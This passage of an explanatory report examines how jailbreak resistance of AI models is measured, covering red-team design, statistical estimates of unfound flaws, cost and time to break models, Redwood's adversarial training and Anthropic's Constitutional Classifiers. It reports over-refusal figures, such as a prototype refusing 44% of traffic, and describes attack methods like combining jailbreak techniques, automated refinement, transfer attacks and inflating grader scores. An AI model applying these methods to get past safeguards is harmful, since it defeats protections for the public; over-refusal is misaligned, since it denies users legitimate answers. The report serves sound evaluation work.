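However, a running average levels off almost automatically as attacks accumulate. After 270 attacks, another 15 could have moved it by only about three percentage points, even if they had all succeeded or all failed. The seven curves also settled at very different values, from 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge to 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of this gap comes from differences in the attacks, because each judge's verdicts also steered the later ones. Zhang and colleagues stress that their figures describe what the search found, not how often the model fails in real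 use.

### Who attacks, and with what instructions

The attacker made even more difference than the judge. Zhang and colleagues paired each of the seven models as attacker with each of the seven as judge, with Kimi as the target every time. GPT-5.5's attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time on average, and Gemini's 12.7%. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation in the 49 results, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. They ran each pairing only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance. Still, a developer who had used only Gemini as the attacker would have thought Kimi far more robust than one who had used only GPT-5.5.

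Feffer and Sinha studied six industry cases and found that the teams were made up of experts chosen for their knowledge, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or language models. The crowds had limited time and tended to return to risks where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. Experts had more time and explored different risks in more detail. None of the cases combined a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources, which Feffer and Sinha think might produce more variety because workers would feel less pressure to go for easy successes. They also recommend that reports name any significant risks that the team knowingly left out. This would take a developer very little effort and would stop readers from assuming that an untested area is safe.

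The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change results, including which risks the team covers. It adds that teams with little access or few resources are especially likely to miss flaws.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions experimentally. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways instructions differ, such as length, the choice of risk and whether they define harm. They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one also named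 a particular poison.

The researchers gave 45 sets of instructions to the same attacking model, collected 100 attacks from each set, and tried every attack on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The broadest and the most specific instructions led to higher success rates than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined harm explicitly.

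The effect of the level of detail is the most trustworthy of these because the researchers varied it deliberately. Length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their effects are harder to separate from other differences between those texts. The attacker was a language model, and people may respond differently. But if the result about definitions holds for people, it creates a problem for Heron, because a testable claim needs a precise definition of a break, and giving testers that definition may make them find fewer breaks. The developer could give the graders the full definition but give some of the testers only a looser description, then compare what those testers find with what the other testers find.

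Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because instructions limit in advance which harms an exercise can find. They want developers to publish the instructions along with the results.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have ways of estimating how much a search has missed. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on Heron and sort the failures into types, and 12 of the types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt will show a new type is

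*number of types seen exactly once / number of attempts* = 12/10,000 = 0.12%.

This is because any one of the 10,000 attempts could have come last, and it would have shown a new type only if no other attempt in the record was of that type, which is true of 12 attempts. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how many theorems language models know. It explains that things seen only once or twice indicate that many others, about equally rare, haven't appeared yet.

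The estimate measures the total chance of seeing a new type of failure, not the number of undiscovered flaws or how severe they are. A chance of 0.12% could come from one flaw that appears once in about 830 attempts, or from 1,200 flaws that each appear once in a million. In either case, about 1,200 out of a million user attempts of the same kind would show a type of failure that the testers never saw.

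According to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the method in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use such estimates to judge how many species they have yet to find. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, which automatically feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Each input is treated as a captured animal, and each distinct behaviour of the software as a species.

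Böhme wanted to estimate the residual risk, the chance that a bug remains after a fuzzing run has found none. An estimate based on the types of failure seen exactly once would be zero, because the run produced no failures. The alternative is to count all kinds of behaviour, such as which parts of the code an input reaches. If every new bug would show up as new behaviour, the chance of seeing a new bug can't be higher than the chance of seeing new behaviour. Heron's developer would have the same problem if the red team found no failures, and could count kinds of answer instead. But someone would have to decide whether two evasive answers from a chatbot are of the same kind, whereas software can record exactly which code ran.

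How the graders sort failures into types can determine the estimate. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 attempts on Heron were failures. If the graders treat every failure as its own type, the estimate is 4%, and if they put all of them into one type, it is zero.

Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, uses two teams. One team finds 40 flaws, and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are among the first team's 40. The first team therefore found two thirds of the second team's flaws. If it also found two thirds of all flaws, there are about 60 in total:

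*total* ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about ten remain.

This works only if the teams search independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. Suppose instead that Heron has 18 easy flaws, which both teams find, and 132 hard ones, of which one team happens to find 22 and the other 12. On average, they would share two of the hard flaws. The teams would again find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 in common, but Heron has 150 flaws, and 100 of them remain unfound. Two red teams that read the same papers and try the same published jailbreaks will tend to underestimate the total in this way. If the teams divide the work between them, they share few finds and the estimate comes out too high.

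Good-Turing has a similar weakness when attackers adapt. The formula assumes that every attempt is a random draw from the same source, but a tester who finds a new kind of break normally tries it again to confirm it, so it no longer counts as seen once. If the testers repeated all 12 of Heron's rare failures, the estimate would fall from 0.12% to zero, even though they had learned nothing about what other kinds of break might exist. Automated systems like CART constantly repeat attacks because they are built to return to those that succeed. Even a sound estimate would apply only to more attacks of the same kind.

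A partial remedy is to have testers work alone and count each person's whole session as one draw, as Kaur does with campaigns. But a session can contain several types of failure, and the standard Good-Turing formula allows only one type per draw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) allows several types per draw and gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure. The bound is also designed to stay valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. Counting whole sessions as draws deals with repetition within a session, but not with testers who all think alike.

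### A stopping rule from driving simulation

Engineers who test self-driving software need to know when to stop too. Some of them now use simulators that generate traffic which reacts to the car, so the number of possible tests is endless. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose to stop when three quantities fall below limits chosen by the tester. The first two are measured over a recent window of runs. The right-hand column adapts them to Heron:

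| Quantity | In the driving test | For Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in coverage | New combinations of road conditions, behaviour and outcome | New cells of the grid that testers have seriously attacked |
| New failures | New kinds of valid driving failure | New kinds of confirmed break |
| Uncertainty | Width of the interval for the probability of failure | Width of the interval for the share of people who succeed |

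The share of runs spoiled by the simulator must also stay below a threshold, and no required combination may have an unresolved gap.

For this rule, Cui and colleagues record the conditions a tester requested separately from those that occurred. If the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces cars in daylight, the run doesn't count towards coverage of rainy nights. In one trial, 304 of 360 runs took place fully as requested. A red team should keep the same records, because a tester told to attack Heron in Vietnamese may switch back to English.

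They also discard failures that the simulator caused, such as an emergency stop where a road on the map was disconnected. These made up 690 of the 1,219 events in one set of simulator logs. In red-teaming, a grader's mistakes can similarly produce apparent failures that the model did not cause.

In a demonstration on an artificial collection of runs, their method reached its stopping point after 66 runs. A method that pursued only coverage needed 109 and achieved higher coverage, but it accepted spoiled runs. The limit on new failures is hard to apply because testers have to agree on what is new. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels on 141 runs, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over duplicates. Testers would probably find it no easier to agree on which breaks of a chatbot are new.

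Cui and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show that any amount of testing is enough for safety. The rule only indicates when the tester will learn little from more tests of the same kind. A car that crashed in a third of its runs could meet all three limits if it kept crashing in familiar ways. Heron's developer would therefore have to add a limit on the break rate itself, such as the 1 in 500 in its claim.

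The window also has to be long enough. If each attempt has a 1% chance of showing a new kind of break, 100 attempts in a row will show none 37% of the time. A developer who checks after every attempt will have many chances to find such a run. For Heron, it would be safer to fix the length of the window in advance and give the final window to a new team that hasn't seen the earlier attacks.

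## Can resistance be measured by the time or money a break costs?

Break rates can't distinguish two models if testers eventually break both. AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, but some took them far longer than others. Security engineers deal with this by measuring how much work an attack takes. If Heron's developer could show that breaking Heron takes a thousand hours on average, the developer would have a good argument that few people will break it in three hours.

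### How testers rate a safe

UL, an American company that writes safety standards and tests products against them, rates safes by how long they resist burglars. Under its standard UL 687, the door of a safe rated TL-15 has to withstand 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills and similar equipment. For TL-30, the time is 30 minutes and the tools include power saws. Higher ratings add cutting torches and eventually explosives. The testers know how the safe is built, and the clock runs only while they are working on it. For the TL ratings, they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it.

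Burglars can still open a safe with a TL-30 rating, but the rating means that guards who arrive within half an hour will probably be in time. It also specifies the attacker's tools, the effort and what counts as a break-in, which are among the details missing from the claim about Heron.

Cryptographers use a similar measure called the work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that tests of AI models usually report only how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. If one model complies on the first try and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries gives them the same score.

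### FAR.AI's prices for four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards uses the same techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work well.

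The researchers tried these combinations on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them highly technical and half openly malicious. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

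| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one domain. The cost per find is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that the search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't include the cost of writing the software or replacing accounts that a developer suspends.

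Expertise greatly reduced the work. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so someone with the same experience would need to try only one or two combinations. The expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries.

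FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one of these results. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The researchers checked their automatic grader against human judgments of 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the true breaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If it misses breaks at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that works on 95% of requests would score about 73% and narrowly fail to count as universal. The counts of zero are less likely to be far too low. Human reviewers read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, and found no breaks after rechecking the disputed answers.

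The leaderboard doesn't measure over-refusal, because FAR.AI sent no harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all the plain harmful requests before the model began to answer, including the technical ones that state no bad intent. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked only 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests at that stage and left the model to refuse the rest. The results don't show how many chemistry students Fable 5 would also turn away.

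### What "more than $14,200" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and Sol, so it couldn't calculate a cost per find. It reports instead that one would cost more than $14,200 to find, if it exists. If that figure were the amount FAR.AI spent without success, as a reader could easily assume, the evidence would support an average cost of only about a third as much.

This is the rule of three with dollars in place of testers. If each dollar spent has the same small chance of success, and a search costing *S* dollars finds nothing, the 95% lower bound on the average cost *M* is

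*M* ≈ *S*/3.

A developer that spends $30,000 on a fruitless search can claim an average cost above $10,000, but not above $30,000.

FAR.AI has already made this correction, so the $14,200 should not be divided by three again. An appendix to the leaderboard estimates the average cost roughly as

*price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tested / expected number of successes*,

and raises it if the successful combinations are near copies of one another. When there were no successes, the researchers followed the rule of three and put 3 in place of the expected number.

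They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. That is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500.

The $14,200 figure is also less precise than it looks. By the formula, it should depend on each model's prices and on how the attacker screens combinations. But it is the same for all twelve pairs of model and domain where the attacker found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the cheap first screening, although skipping it makes Grok 4.5 roughly five to seven times as expensive to break in the other domains. The figure seems to be a common ceiling, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol.

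To claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold, FAR.AI compares this ceiling with the $58 for Grok 4.5, which comes from a simpler calculation. By the appendix's method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. For an attacker who skips the screening, Gemini's figure in the cyber domain is $6,200, nearly half the ceiling. The order of the models stays the same in all of FAR.AI's checks, but the size of the gap depends on the attacker the researchers assume. The order of the domains can also change with the method. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by spending per find, at $24, but the most expensive of its four broken domains by the appendix's method, at $206.

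The average cost of a break can be converted into the kind of probability that Heron's claim needs. If each dollar spent has the same chance of success and a break costs *M* dollars on average, an attacker with $20 succeeds with a probability of about 20/*M*. Keeping that probability below 1 in 500 requires an average cost above $10,000. FAR.AI's bound for Fable 5 and Sol exceeds $10,000, but it is for a universal jailbreak, and a single answer is enough to break Heron. Against Grok 4.5, someone with FAR.AI's software and $20 would find a universal jailbreak about 29% of the time.

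### Hours of expert work

AISI measures resistance by how long its experts take to build a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. AISI's team took about ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, which is the 40-fold difference in AISI's trends report. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, which Davies attributes to developers concentrating their investment on a few dangerous subjects. Among the latest models from different developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

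Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten minutes covers only applying a public jailbreak that the team already knew, while the seven hours included finding a new one, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement in the safeguards. On the other hand, Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team was better at attacking by the time it tested the second model, the comparison understates the improvement.

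Luck also matters if each figure comes from a single successful search. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour. If it breaks a model after six hours, the true average could plausibly be from 1.6 to 237 hours (the 95% confidence interval). Break times for two equally resistant models would differ by a factor of ten or more in nearly one in five comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in about one in twenty. Experts' times probably vary less than this, because some stages of a search take a while even when the team is lucky. A single break time is still weak evidence of resistance, so a developer that wants to publish one should have several teams start from scratch and report all their times.

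More recent jailbreaks took no longer than the seven hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours.

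AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and apparently didn't make the model any less capable. AISI found them despite OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI reports used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that search would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200.

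### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held in one test and fell in the other

FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Sol, while AISI's experts found one in every round. The tests differed in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Its software could send a scripted follow-up, but it never changed an attack in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, which it describes as especially effective against the most robust models, because running them against hundreds of requests would have cost too much. AISI's experts, by contrast, could study each refusal and try something else.

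FAR.AI graded written answers in a chat, whereas AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working while Sol carried out long technical tasks. Long tasks give an attacker more opportunities because they contain many steps that look harmless on their own.

Finally, AISI and FAR.AI tested different versions. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported before launch, and FAR.AI tested the public product in mid-July. Some of the difference could be real improvement, although AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. AISI broke it, OpenAI made updates, and FAR.AI then found no universal jailbreak. Replaying AISI's jailbreaks on the public versions, or FAR.AI's combinations on the earlier ones, would show how much the fixes contributed.

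A safe can likewise resist drills for half an hour but a torch for only five minutes, and the two results are consistent. But UL names the tools in its rating, while "no universal jailbreak found" sounds like a property of the model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as positive controls, showing that FAR.AI's method finds weaknesses in poorly defended models. The results on Sol suggest that the method can miss weaknesses that a few hours of expert work would find.

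Franco's study of Fable 5 counts each confirmed break, while FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on three quarters of requests. Franco confirmed breaks in a few percent of attempts and concluded that even the most heavily tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". An attack that works on one request in twenty is far below FAR.AI's threshold, so Fable 5 could pass the leaderboard and still give Franco hundreds of harmful answers. Franco's measure is the relevant one for Heron, where one answer counts as a break.

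### Counting attempts and computation

Effort can also be measured in attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, for 54 models. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both of which Gray Swan added in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, though repetition alone would produce some of that effect.

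But one attempt can cost far more than another. An attack may consist of a ready-made template, or it may require a computer to test more than a hundred variations of a prompt before each try. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. Processing a text takes roughly

*2 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

operations, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the units of text it handles. They add up this cost for the target model, for any model that writes the attacks, and for the grader. Then they plot the share of requests broken against the computation spent, and read off how much an attacker needs to break half of them.

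They tested ten small models that anyone can download, allowing up to ten tries per request with each of three kinds of attack: templates, rewriting by another model, and a mathematical search that requires access to the target's internals. The table gives the computation needed to break half the requests, in trillions of operations, for three of the comparisons:

| Comparison | Templates | Mathematical search |
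|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, smallest version | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, largest version tested | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, after last stage | 25.7 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 189.0 |

Later training lowered the cost of breaking Tulu 3. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, safety training slightly raised the cost of attacking with templates but made the mathematical search much more successful. A single cost figure for these models would have hidden these differences. The cost also varied about fivefold between categories of harm for the model with extra safety training.

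The largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to break by mathematical search as the smallest, mostly because it is about 15 times as large and each step of the search takes more computation on a larger model. Only a little of the increase came from needing more steps. An attacker can sometimes avoid the extra computation by preparing attacks on a small model and using them on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this, the attacks succeeded on 15% of the requests.

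Computation is a useful unit for comparing automated attacks, but a poor guide to whether an attacker can afford one. The mathematical searches took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is at most five cents. Even if a better model made the attack 20 times as expensive, it would cost only $1 per request, which is too little to deter anyone. A person typing to Heron in a web browser mainly uses time, and almost no computation of their own.

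### Falling costs and free copies

A safe's rating stays informative for years because burglars' tools change slowly, but the time or money needed to break an AI model can drop within months because attackers can use other AI models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system to refine attacks, which turned a fairly ineffective jailbreak into a universal one.

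Forecasts of what a break will cost can be far off, as a recent test of hacking ability shows. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An automated jailbreaker also has to find a way through an unfamiliar defense, although Astra was attacking a network rather than another model's safeguards, and AISI tested it without the public version's protections against hacking. If the cost of finding a jailbreak halved every six months, one that costs $14,200 today would cost about $900 in two years. A cost figure therefore needs a date, a list of the tools used and a plan for repeating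 the test.

A more serious objection to prices like FAR.AI's is that a jailbreak, once found, can be shared with any number of people. If 1,000 people split the cost of one that took $14,200 to find, each would pay $14.20, which is within the $20 budget of Heron's attacker. A break can also take little time once someone else has found the attack, as AISI's ten-minute break with a known attack shows.

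People who copy public jailbreaks do face some obstacles. FAR.AI's researchers rewrote the techniques they collected because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that are public. FAR.AI also says that people can find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but its prices apply only to attackers who have FAR.AI's software for combining them. Developers should therefore report the cost of finding a jailbreak separately from the cost of using a public one, as smartcard evaluators do, and should also report how long a jailbreak takes to patch.

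The time it takes to find a jailbreak also matters more if the developer is monitoring for attacks. A safe only has to hold until the guards arrive, and seven hours of failed attempts on dangerous subjects give a developer time to notice and suspend the account. If the developer doesn't monitor, or the attacker can open a new account in a minute, the seven hours only delay the attacker.

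## Does repeated attacking and fixing lead to a model that holds?

If fixes work, each round of attacking and fixing should make the next break harder to find. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation whose plan Scott Alexander described, measured whether this happens.

### Redwood's experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Redwood built. It read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, trying again until its classifier detected no injury. Redwood chose injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe, partly because people without special training can recognise them.

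The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 contractor-labelled examples based on fan fiction. Then they ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as almost certainly safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

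They measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a passage that fooled the classifier:

| | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The doubling is fairly trustworthy. In the main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day without saying which one it was, so the contractors couldn't have tried less hard against the later versions. They also found, in an earlier version of the paper, that passages written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the older ones. Most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were therefore ones the training had missed rather than new ones caused by the fixes.

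But doubling is a small gain compared with what Heron needs. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute, keeping the chance of a break within three hours below 1 in 500 requires an average of about 1,500 hours per break. Getting there from 44 minutes would take eleven more doublings. This calculation isn't a forecast for chatbots, because Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score as they typed and Heron's attacker can't.

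The three rounds also made no measurable difference to ordinary failures. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations included an injury. The baseline classifier cut this to about 0.003% before anyone had attacked it, and the estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%. Each of those two estimates rests on two missed injuries in a test set of 100,033 passages, which is too few to distinguish them. The classifiers achieved these low rates by being so strict that they rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, and readers rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot user whose harmless question is refused gets no answer.

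Redwood Research wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never failed. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team concedes that it "fell well short of that target" and regrets the positive tone of its original announcement. After the paper came out, a team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to come up with a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

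The team also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable on other inputs. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept using it, and Redwood updated the classifier only once while they were working with the tool. Retraining the classifier after each of many small batches of attacks might have forced the contractors to look for other weaknesses.

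Redwood Research doesn't regard the project as proof that repeated attacking and fixing can't work, because the execution had too many flaws. The classifier hadn't learned properly from its training. With the cut-off at 50% instead of the strict one, it let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which described injuries. A larger model might have done much better.

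### Passing by luck

Redwood's contractors kept finding failures, so the researchers could compare how long the failures took to find. But if a developer repeats the attacking and fixing until a test finds no failures, that result can be luck.

Suppose 1% of ordinary users could break Heron, and the developer tests each version on a new panel of 100 people. Someone breaks it, and the developer makes a fix that blocks that person's exact prompt and nothing else, so the break rate stays at 1%. The next panel still has a 37% chance of finding nothing, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. The chance that at least one of five such panels finds nothing is

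1 − (1 − 0.37)^5 ≈ 90%.

The developer stops at the first clean panel and sincerely believes that the last fix worked. That panel is a good test of 100 people when looked at alone, and the problem shows only in the full record. If each of the first four panels had one break and the fifth had none, there were four breaks among 500 people, or 0.8%, which is about what we would expect if the fixes had done nothing. A developer should therefore publish every round, including those the model failed.

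Larger panels reduce the problem but don't remove it. If none of 300 people break a model, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1% on its break rate. But a model with a break rate of exactly 1% would pass a single round 5% of the time and have a 22% chance of passing at least one of five rounds.

The developer can keep the total risk at 5% by fixing the panel sizes in advance and making each later round stricter. One way is to allow a 2.5% chance of passing by luck in the first round and half as much in each round after that. However many rounds there are, the allowances never add up to more than 5%. For Heron's limit of 1 in 500, this gives:

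| Round | Allowed chance of passing by luck | Testers who must all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,843 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2,189 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 2,536 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 2,882 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3,228 |

Each round needs only about 350 more people than the one before, and the developer can end a round as soon as someone breaks the model. Formal testing is still expensive, which is a good reason not to start it too early. Before then, the developer can attack and fix the model as often as it likes without any statistical penalty, as long as none of those practice rounds can end the loop.

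Fresh testers can expose fixes that only work against the habits of the people who supplied the attacks, as Redwood suspects happened with its contractors. They don't reduce the effect of luck, because the 90% above already assumes a new panel each time. Returning testers may also have run out of ideas, in which case they will find nothing whether or not the model has improved. Their experience is useful in practice rounds, but it disqualifies them from the formal test of Heron, which requires inexperienced testers.

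### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the list or generate more examples.

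Anthropic invited 405 people to the 2025 test in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, and fewer than half of them became active. Its best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, nine of which showed substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

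Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The prototype probably failed by the definition in Heron's claim, where one answer is enough to count as a break, because more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question. However, Anthropic thinks many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had found ways to raise their scores from the automatic grader, such as getting the model to write very long answers.

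The updated design raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and participants defeated this approach at the end of the public demo. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so a stronger incentive may partly explain the late breaks.

Further testing turned up two classes of attack on the design. Both worked because one classifier read only the user's requests and another read only the model's answers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a version that reads requests and answers together, and on two successors that do this with less compute. The table compares all three with the older design. A high-risk break here is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

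| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Combined, with cheap first screening | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The break rate fell by more than half when Anthropic combined the classifiers, and by about another 40% in the final version. There were so few breaks, though, that much of this drop could be chance. If the final version were no better than the separate classifiers, and every query had the same chance of success, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 1 would still occur about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 50% for the final version against its immediate predecessor. The three newer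 versions together had eight breaks in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a difference that large from the separate classifiers only about 4% of the time. So the combined design is probably harder to break, but it isn't clear that the later refinements made it more resistant. Many queries come from the same person, so all of this evidence is weaker than the calculations imply.

The test changed along with the defence. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. The classifiers also protected different Claude models. Better information and a larger prize should help attackers, but the lower payments may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six of the eight questions.

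In the bounty programme, paid volunteers sent hundreds of thousands of queries, and none found a universal jailbreak for the version whose first screening step uses little compute. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic wrote that participants had not yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version. They had spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk break took 30 hours to find. In the public demo, one participant found a universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of combined effort. At that rate, 1,736 hours would produce no universal jailbreak 63% of the time, so finding none in the final version is compatible with no improvement.

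Progress on over-refusal is much clearer. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals for the final version, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that its own table gives for the separate classifiers. But the 2025 prototype had refused 44% of traffic, nearly 900 times as much as the final version, and neither test produced a universal jailbreak. Even if the classifiers are no harder to break than the prototype was, they now provide that resistance with very few refusals, whereas the prototype refused too often to be usable.

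### Do fixes stop attacks that nobody has tried?

The loop of attacking and fixing can only end if fixes generalise to new attacks. A developer who blocks attacks one at a time will never finish, because there are too many ways to phrase a request.

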